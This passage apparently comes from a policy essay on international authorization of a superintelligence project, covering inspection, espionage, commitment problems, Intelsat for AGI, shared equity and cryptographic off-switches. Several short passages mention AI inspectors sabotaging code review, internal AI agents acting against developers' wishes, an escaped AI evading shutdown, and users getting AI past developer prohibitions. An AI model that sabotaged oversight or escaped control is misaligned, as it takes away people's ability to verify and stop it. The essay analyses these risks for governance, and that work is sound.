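If an approval somehow proved that the owners meant no harm, the rival's *p* would consist entirely of the risk of an accident. The earlier limits would still apply, so a rival that feared for its survival would hold back only if it put that risk below about 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer a much stricter limit. They cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who was willing to accept a risk of three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

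The owners would suffer from a loss of control too, but that may not make them careful. In Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size cancels out when each decides whether to move first, and a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race. This result assumes that the race has already begun and that the loser gets almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and a large enough shared danger can keep both from racing.

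Few of the diplomats voting on whether to approve a project could judge the safety evidence themselves. A body that wanted to reassure rivals about accidents would therefore need technical staff with the power to refuse an unsafe project, even one with a peaceful purpose.

### Why inspection can help an attacker

Owners with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection, for a reason Coe and Vaynman (2019) give in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are so expensive that both sides could usually do better with a deal, and inspectors with enough access could confirm that nobody was cheating. But the same access might show the other side how to win a war. Sometimes any deal transparent enough to deter cheating would also reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal.

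In their model, states can make a *closed deal*, which has no inspections, if their spies and satellites are good enough. Otherwise they need an *open deal*, which is possible only if inspectors learn little beyond whether the other side is complying. If inspectors learned nothing else, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could have unlimited access and would notice cheating at once.

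Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding weapons programs and for keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Safer inspections would have removed one good reason for Iraq to refuse, though they might not have prevented the war, since Iraq also doubted that Washington would ever lift its sanctions.

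Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its stores. The great powers did limit battleships. Each one took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work.

Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspection to make it safer, as they did for the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then realized that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides agreed on more limited visits and on permanent monitoring of one missile factory. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart with a device that measured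 neutrons from their warheads. Thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, and watched every truck that left. They were there for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

An AI project has secrets of several kinds, and each kind of access risks revealing a different one.

| What inspectors would examine | What it could show | What it could give away |
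|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | What the system can do | The system itself |
| Training code and methods | Whether AI systems are designing their successors | Techniques for catching up |
| Chips, power and cooling | How large a training run is possible | Weak points for sabotage |
| A full list of sites | Whether the project has undeclared data centers | Targets for missiles |

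Model weights are the most sensitive part of an AI project. An American inspector at the Votkinsk missile plant could learn the shape of a missile but could not take it, whereas weights are a file, and anyone who copies them has the finished system. This is one reason few people want to invite an adversary to join a project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a frontier AI partnership between the United States and its allies and rejects including an adversary because of the risk of espionage and theft. It suggests that adversaries could instead monitor one another, with methods adapted from the START nuclear treaties.

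*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what work they are doing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI development, and that states could protect many of their secrets by training the superintelligence away from the sites where they run military AI.

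Whether they are right depends on whether projects share facilities with other work. A government that expects others to inspect a project could build a separate site for it. But Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence analysis, and companies have little reason to separate these unless someone requires it. An authorizing body could make separation a condition of approval.

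Under this rule, inspection is most dangerous when it reveals how to attack the project but doesn't settle what the project is doing. If inspection lowers *p* to 0.2, the rival attacks only if *s*, the chance that an attack works, is above about 83%, so the owners can reveal a fair amount without prompting an attack. If inspectors learn how the power and cooling systems work but can't agree on what the project is training, *p* stays at 0.3 and the rival attacks if *s* is above about 43%.

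Daley expects such problems to worsen one another. Owners who fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

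### Which methods are ready

Some of the simplest checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, if the owners let them in. A rival would then know how much computing power the project has, but not what the project is using it for.

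Checking the work itself is more complicated. *If you can't trust then verify*, another LessWrong post, describes a method based on repeating some of the project's calculations:

1. The operator of the data center gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each output.
2. The verifier chooses outputs to audit, at random if it likes.
3. The operator copies the inputs and model weights into a secure audit area inside the data center.
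4. A computer belonging to each side repeats the calculation, and the two sides check the result.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system that operators could add to existing chips, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. The operator can't predict which outputs the verifier will choose, and the weights don't leave the site. Guards and inspectors would still be needed to make sure the equipment was wired correctly. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant suggests starting with checks on how companies run finished models, because methods for verifying training aren't ready. That order is awkward for authorization, since a frightened rival cares most about what the project is training.

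Cryptography may help protect the secrets. An article in Lawfare explains that a company can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result is correct without showing anyone the data. The United States and China could use such techniques to check each other's compliance. But the proof covers only the data the company feeds in, so inspectors would still have to make sure it hadn't left out a second data center.

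Undeclared work is a serious problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research and says that some aren't ready to use. It cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight top-end chips. Nobody can reliably find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, so it is easier to detect. A clean inspection of an approved project could therefore be reasonably good evidence about large training runs but poor evidence about secret research.

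People may notice things that machines don't detect. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers, and cites an American program for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests stationing auditors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors who see the same staff every day might be the best source of information about who really controls a project, but they would also learn a lot of secrets.

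Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose using AI systems as inspectors, which would examine the project's code and commands on site and give outsiders a "simple compliance verdict". Human inspectors can't do this as easily because they remember what they have seen. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the AI would be a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. In principle, this removes the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman add that both sides would have to trust the monitor. That may be difficult, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN's inspectors in Iraq.

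Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea of having an AI review the code speculative but increasingly plausible. Scher thinks it would be difficult to ensure that the AI reviews the right code every time. The owners might also fool the AI, or it might do the review badly or even sabotage it. AI companies already use AI to review code for bugs, but programmers who want to fix a bug have no reason to hide it from the reviewer.

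One experiment suggests that AI inspectors may also be unreliable at recognizing real proof of safety and disregarding empty assurances. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested how AI agents decide whether to share confidential information when they have different evidence that their environment is secure. Merely telling them that the environment was confidential made them share more. All ten models shared less after a failed security check, but their responses to a successful check varied, and a few even became more guarded. This evidence is indirect, because the agents were protecting secrets rather than inspecting anything.

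Even a one-word verdict may reveal more than the parties intend. Daley points out that a long series of verdicts, combined with satellite images and data on electricity use, could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments. He wants the parties to test in advance how much information each method leaks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run project set up a separate team to develop verification technology. The team would have to start work well before diplomats needed the technology.

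### Whether espionage could replace inspection

If a rival's spies could see everything that inspectors would see, approval would give the rival no new information, though it could still add political cover and a penalty for attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. Satellites can also find the largest data centers. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the SALT I arms control agreement possible in 1972, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964.

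An AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem gives several reasons to expect espionage to work less well against AI. Intelligence agencies can track chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for analysts to interpret, and spies may have to watch many laboratories at once.

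Mistakes in either direction could be dangerous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new kind of model. The commentary also argues that the United States is easier to spy on than China, because its society is more open and its laboratories have had poor security. If so, espionage would be a better substitute for inspecting an American project than for inspecting a Chinese one.

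AI espionage also differs from counting battleships because a spy who can observe a project closely may be able to steal it. The project's owners will try to keep such spies out, and if they succeed, the rival will know less about the project and may fear it more. Better security could therefore increase the need for inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but MAIM relies on rival states being able to see into projects. A company would find it hard to keep out rogue actors while letting in hackers from rival states.

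Even accurate intelligence has limited uses. A leader who learns from a spy that a foreign project is harmless can't easily explain this to a nervous public without exposing the spy, while an inspectors' report is easier to cite. The project's owners may also plant false information. They can try to deceive inspectors too, but inspectors can ask questions and demand to see other rooms.

States can make espionage more reliable by agreeing not to obstruct it. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and similar means, and prohibited interference. An international body could attach a similar condition to its approval, for example by requiring the owners not to disguise data centers or hide their power supply. This would make the project somewhat more transparent without admitting foreign inspectors.

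### Outside evaluators at AI companies

American AI companies have already given at least one outside organization sensitive access. In a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, a danger that legal approval can't rule out. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

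METR also tries to show where readers have to take its word. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses a report by Anthropic, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on an earlier version of the report that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication. METR tried to mark any conclusions that relied on evidence the public couldn't see.

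METR's work shows that companies will open their most capable models to an outside organization they trust. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same for a rival state. It would also do little to reassure that state, because METR has no duty to answer Beijing's questions, and a Chinese official can't tell whether a redaction conceals a trade secret or a military program.

States usually insist on checking for themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral cases and in about half of the multilateral ones, where treaty bodies or other outside organizations did the rest. An authorizing body could build on exercises like METR's by adding inspectors the rival helped choose, though American companies would probably want much stricter limits on what those inspectors could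 see.

### What authorization adds to inspection

METR's access depended on the companies' consent, and a rival needs a firmer guarantee. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to provide one, by giving states leverage to demand inspection. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a red line unless it can see the line being crossed, and seeing that requires the inspection the threat is meant to secure. MIRI thinks states could escape this circularity by threatening other targets, which would be far more dangerous.

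If authorization makes other states less likely to attack or sanction a project, the project's owners have a reason to admit inspectors in exchange for it, even if nobody has threatened them. They would have no such reason if everyone ignored the authorizing body's decisions. The approval also has to be worth more to the owners than the secrets they expect to lose through inspection.

Authorization can also settle in advance what inspectors should look for. Without agreed limits, inspectors might find that a project's AI systems do 80% of its research and still not know whether that was allowed. MIRI warns that developers could approach an intelligence recursion in steps that are each too small to justify a response. It prefers earlier limits that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as those on chip production or on how many chips a developer can bring together. An authorizing body could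 write such limits into a project's approval, along with a rule for revising them as AI becomes more efficient.

If Anyone Builds It's model treaty shows what a legal right of access might involve. *Article X* would let members demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 times a year in each country. Both the accusing and the accused state would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. *Article IX* would place the treaty organization's auditors inside high-risk companies. The treaty aims to stop the development of superintelligence rather than license it, but the same powers would suit an authorizing body.

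Inspection rights can fail in practice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Iran canceled its arrangement for resuming safeguards when the IAEA's findings went against it. But a state's refusal to grant access is a more informative warning if it had promised that access.

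Rivals can create these rights and limits themselves, without an international body. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the INF Treaty, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI. An international body would matter more if the rivals wanted other states to help punish violations, or if the project's chips were spread over many countries. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would let outsiders stop a project as well as watch it.

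Inspection accounts for most of the reduction in *p*, but authorization also contributes because it affects how inspectors get in and what they measure. Without inspection, authorization can still raise *c*, the cost of attacking, but this deters only a narrow range of rivals and does not reduce the risk of accidents. It would be most useful as a temporary measure before inspectors report. For example, the findings of the weak inspectors, with a *d* of 0.4, would lower *p* from 0.3 to 0.20. Before they report, the left side of the rule is 11.5, so a rival attacks if its cost is 10. If approval raises that cost to 12, the rival waits, and once the findings arrive it no longer wants to attack. Neither approval nor inspection alone would have deterred it for the whole period.

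Inspectors have to report their findings while there is still time to act on them. Daley warns that monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developers have finished and copied the model are too late to give warning. Tan similarly concludes that verification can slow a race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side might break out. An approval would therefore be safer if it covered one stage of training at a time and expired unless inspectors reported on that stage before the next began.

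## Whether authorization can bind a project once it succeeds

A rival may have a reason to attack an AI project even if inspectors with full access find that its owners sincerely intend to leave other states alone, because success could free the owners from every promise they made. This is the *commitment problem*, a state's inability to bind itself now to show restraint later, when it is much stronger.

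### Why sincerity may not be enough

In the standard account, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is costly, there is always some peaceful division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. To show why they may still fight, he imagines two states that repeatedly divide a prize while one of them grows stronger.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 a year and that each state values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 10.

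1. The states are equally strong this year, so each would have an even chance of winning the whole stream in a war. After subtracting 0.5 for the cost of fighting, war is worth 4.5 to each.
2. An equal split forever is worth 5 to each, so both prefer it to war.
3. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 90%. It can then demand 95% of the prize every year, and the other state will give in because fighting would bring it no more.
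4. The declining state foresees this. Even if the rising state hands over this year's whole prize, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. War now is worth 4.5, so the declining state attacks.

In general, let the rising state's chance of winning be *w*₁ now and *w*₂ later, let *δ* be the weight on next year's prize, and let *k* be the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks if

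$$\delta w_2-w_1>k(1-\delta)^2.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005.

The declining state in this account fears the peace it will have to accept later, even though it expects no attack and neither side lies or misjudges the other. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had a strong incentive to push harder once it was stronger, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it probably made German leaders more willing to risk war. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in surprise attacks and in disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever got it.

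Delaney applies the argument to superintelligence. International pressure normally gives states a reason to keep their promises, but it would no longer work on a state with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no opponent could stop it. Delaney thinks this problem adds more to the danger of war in the run-up to superintelligence than states' private information does.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons a promise of restraint may not hold. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds as dominance comes within reach. In the paper's model, a rival that would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated tolerates a restrained project only if it puts the chance of such a change at 10% or less. The rule for the rival's choice allows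 a higher chance, because an attack may fail and the project may bring benefits, but a large enough chance still leads to an attack. If inspectors rule out accidents and bad intentions, but the rival still sees a 0.3 chance that a later government will use the system against it, *p* is 0.3 and the rival attacks.

Fearon mentions two possible solutions. One is a third party strong enough to guarantee the agreement. An authorizing body could fill this role only if it could force a dominant United States or China to comply, and no existing organization could. The other is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory often let its neighbors make compensating gains, which reduced their reasons to attack it. In AI, the leading state could share chips, model weights and control over data centers.

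### What Intelsat for AGI would offer China

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted terms of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project Intelsat for AGI, after the satellite consortium, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes Washington would refuse that.

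The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would share 15%, so the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Companies could buy some of the remaining 33% but couldn't vote those shares, so the founders' majority in practice would probably be larger.

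China's vote would therefore matter only if the founders disagreed. Major decisions include who may join, which non-members are in "good standing", how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty. The founders, if united, could take away most of China's rights without its consent.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal could change this, because it requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the separate test of the founders' agreement. Under the draft, if China held 15% of the votes, it could join the United States in passing a major decision over the objections of the other eight founders. With the founders' test, the United States would still need five of the eight. The draft would therefore give China far more bargaining power and America's allies far less.

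| Term | Founders | China | If the US reneged after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 67% between them | A vote that matters if the founders split | Washington could ignore the votes |
| Off-switches | Access for every founder's leaders | None | Founders could stop the data centers, if the switches still worked |
| Model weights | An encrypted part each, with two thirds needed to unlock them | None | Founders could withhold their parts, unless a full copy existed |
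| Equity | In proportion to investment | Shares it buys, plus part of a 10% reserve | China would hold an unpaid claim |
| Frontier chips | The right to buy them | The same right, if it joins | China would keep the chips it had |
| Respect for sovereignty | A promise | The same promise | Nothing would remain |

The off-switches and split weights are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. China would gain something from them indirectly, because Germany and Japan don't want to live under an American world government either. But all eight keyholders are American allies or close partners, and China couldn't count on them if the whole coalition turned against it.

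The chips are the part of the package closest to Fearon's compensation, because China would physically possess them whatever Washington later decided. But to stay in good standing, a country may not train a model with more than $10^{27}$ calculations unless the project permits it. China would be giving up its best chance of catching up with the United States in return for American promises.

Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon explains that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

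The timing makes the problem worse, because members could be negotiating permanent terms when the United States least needed anyone's consent. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The original Intelsat is some evidence that early promises can bind a project once it succeeds. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It promised to renegotiate in exchange for quick agreement, and it kept that promise. From 1973, the new terms capped its share at 40% and began to move management away from the American company that had run the system.

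But even with satellites, the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A country with superintelligence might not need anything comparable. The Soviet Union also stayed outside Intelsat and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did little harm because Intersputnik remained small, but a Chinese equivalent in AI would mean a second race to superintelligence.

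### Shares instead of seats

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes developing AGI through a company rather than a consortium of governments. In one version, a publicly traded American corporation leads the work, and people and governments worldwide buy its shares. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country.

This could give China a much larger financial stake than the equity it would receive for good standing under Intelsat for AGI. That plan would divide half of its 10% reserve equally among qualifying countries and the other half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get just under 1% of the total. It could buy more by joining, but it would compete for the 23% on sale to everyone outside the founding group.

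A country could own a large share of the project and still have little control over it. In Bostrom's illustrative share structure, the three classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and key parties might receive the most powerful class as founders' shares. Suppose that class made up 1% of the shares and the weakest class made up the other 99%. If China held 20% of all shares, all in the weakest class, it would collect 20% of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed.

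The main protection in this model comes from the other shareholders, who would include rich and politically connected Americans. A government that wanted to seize the company or cheat foreign investors would have to act against its own elite. Property law is also better tested than any new AI treaty. Bostrom adds practical safeguards, such as public pledges against nationalization and data centers spread over several countries.

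Bostrom admits that rivals might build their own AGI even if they had invested heavily and trusted the US government to respect their property. The government could still restrict sales of the most capable systems, leaving China with dividends but without the technology. Bostrom expects shareholding to make rivals somewhat less desperate, and he intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. It is therefore better suited to easing competition during that period than to constraining the project that succeeds.

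### How firmly the rival must believe the terms

If shared control halves the rival's loss in the base case to 50, the left side of the rule falls from 11.5 to

$$0.5\,[\,0.3\times50-0.7\times10\,]=4.$$

If a share in the results doubles its benefit to 20 and the loss stays at 100, the left side becomes

$$0.5\,[\,0.3\times100-0.7\times20\,]=8.$$

Both results are below the attack cost of 10, so either term is enough to deter a rival that fully believes it. The table also shows how confident the rival must be that the terms will survive the project's success, and what happens if the rival fears for its existence and *L* starts at 1,000.

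| Terms | Left side, *L* = 100 | Belief needed to hold back | Left side, *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | – | 146.5 |
| Loss halved | 4 | above 20% | 71.5 |
| Benefit doubled | 8 | above 43% | 143 |
| Both | 0.5 | above 14% | 68 |

Even a 20% chance that shared control will last would be enough to stop the moderate rival from attacking. The frightened rival would attack even if it were certain that shared control would last. An off-switch that could remove its loss entirely would deter it only if it were more than 91% sure that the switch would work.

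The two percentages for the moderate rival aren't directly comparable, because the two promises come due in different circumstances. The rival collects its benefits only if the project turns out well, when the owner is presumably friendly and somewhat inclined to pay. It needs the off-switch when the owner has turned hostile or lost control, and somebody or something is trying to defeat the switch. A 43% confidence that the dividends will be paid may therefore be easier to justify than a 20% confidence that the switch will work.

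### Whether an off-switch would outlast success

Bostrom describes one design for an off-switch. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which shut down if too few messages arrive. With nine keyholders and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the project.

The value of a key to China depends on how many countries must act together to stop the project. If it takes six, China's key is of little use unless five others agree. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches as part of MAIM. If the United States and China could each halt the other's project alone, China would have real protection, but either country could also use its switch for blackmail in an unrelated dispute.

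Whatever the voting rule, a switch can stop only the machines it is connected to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that an escaped AI, like a computer virus, would be extremely hard to eradicate, and that people might notice their mistake too late. Barnett and Scher list related unresolved questions, including who should control an international off-switch, how widely AI can spread before a switch becomes useless, and how to stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using the switch against other systems.

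A hostile owner has other ways around the lock. Patell and Guest point out that the United States could train a replacement without one. The locked system may also have already designed new weapons that would keep working after it was switched off. Once hospitals, banks and armies depend on the system, shutting it down may do the keyholders themselves too much harm for them to go through with it.

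Delaney suggests building the restraint into the AI. Its developers could specify that it must never help the United States overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Intelsat for AGI describes a milder version, in which members could set limits on the AI's instructions to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet make such rules reliable, since users often get AI systems to do things their developers prohibited. A rule that nobody could remove would also be dangerous if it contained a mistake.

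They instead consider having the United States keep many of its chips as hostages in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An American attack would then have to hit both the victim and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. Intelsat for AGI would place half of its computing power in other founding countries, so China would depend on those countries' willingness to act. The half on American soil would remain if the switches failed.

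In Patell and Guest's model, a hostage deters an aggressive owner only if the owner values it at least as much as the gains from dominance. It may be impossible to find a hostage that valuable. They also examine automatic penalties, which they compare to the procedure in Resolution 2231 that restored UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted otherwise. An automatic shutdown avoids having to assemble a coalition against a superpower, but someone could trigger it with forged evidence.

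These mechanisms work best while the project still needs hardware that other states can reach. That period may be long enough. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, so the restraint would have to last only until then. Rivals will probably also be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse it, so a mechanism that makes abuse somewhat harder could still change their decision about whether to threaten the project.

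### Whether a dominant state would pay

Benefit sharing has an advantage over restraint because a very rich state can easily afford it. If the project's profits equaled today's world economy, China's share of just under 1% would be worth roughly a twentieth of its current national income. That would matter to China and cost the other shareholders little. Bostrom similarly argues that under extreme abundance, even slight generosity from a few owners could satisfy most of what people want.

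Delaney gives a self-interested reason for a state to show moderation even if it is certain to win a confrontation. The confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth, sacrifice trade and perhaps expose some cities to surviving nuclear weapons, so the United States might lose less by paying China than by crushing it. But he also thinks the United States might weaken China while it could, to prevent a challenge later.

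So a promise to pay China is most believable if the payment wouldn't help China compete. Medicines and consumer goods would meet that condition. Advanced chips and unrestricted access to the best models would not, though they would best protect China from a broken promise. And if China cares mainly about relative gains, as Mearsheimer would expect, even a generous dividend would do little to raise *b*.

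A rival would have better reason to count on benefits that arrive early. It can keep the dividends, chips and medicines delivered during development, and each delivery shows that the owner is still sharing the benefits. The deliveries don't prove that the owner will keep sharing after success, since an owner who planned to stop would also share until then. Patell and Guest find that costs the owner bears whatever it does later, such as a flat price for approval, can't help a rival tell a restrained state from an aggressive one.

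### What authorization adds to shared control

If China held a working off-switch, a stock of advanced chips and a large share of the profits, it might not care whether an international body had approved the project. If these halve China's loss, the left side of the rule is 4, so raising the cost of attack from 10 to 12 doesn't change the result. The United States and China could arrange all this in a private contract. On this view, authorization is unnecessary if shared control works and can't make up for it if it fails.

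Institutionalists can reply that formal authorization creates these rights and records them where other governments can see them. A private contract might suffice for two states, but Intelsat for AGI involves nine founders and many other investors. Its treaty would settle who holds the keys, how many keyholders must agree, who gets the profits and what counts as a breach.

The record of the approval matters most when someone uses a shutdown switch. If China shut down an American data center without an agreed right to do so, the United States would call it sabotage and might retaliate. If the approval allowed a shutdown under stated conditions, and China could show that they had been met, other states could accept that China had acted within its rights. China could then stop the project at less risk, and would have less reason to bomb it early.

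Authorization also helps if the rival only partly trusts the new arrangements. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that shared control will last. The left side is then 10.75, so the rival attacks if it would lose 10 by attacking and holds back if approval has raised that loss to 12. Here too, approval is most useful until the partners have installed and tested the switches.

None of this makes a written right enforceable against a state that no longer fears anyone. The authorizing body would therefore have to insist that partners receive their keys, chips and shares before it approved the training run that might make them hard to obtain. It could repeat the exchange at each stage. Fearon observes that when states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power, this kind of war is possible only if the smallest feasible transfer causes a sudden, large change in military strength. If AI progress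 comes in steps small enough for compensation to keep up, a series of approvals could preserve the bargain. But if an intelligence recursion went from parity to dominance within a single approved stage, partners would have no chance to renegotiate before the balance of power changed.
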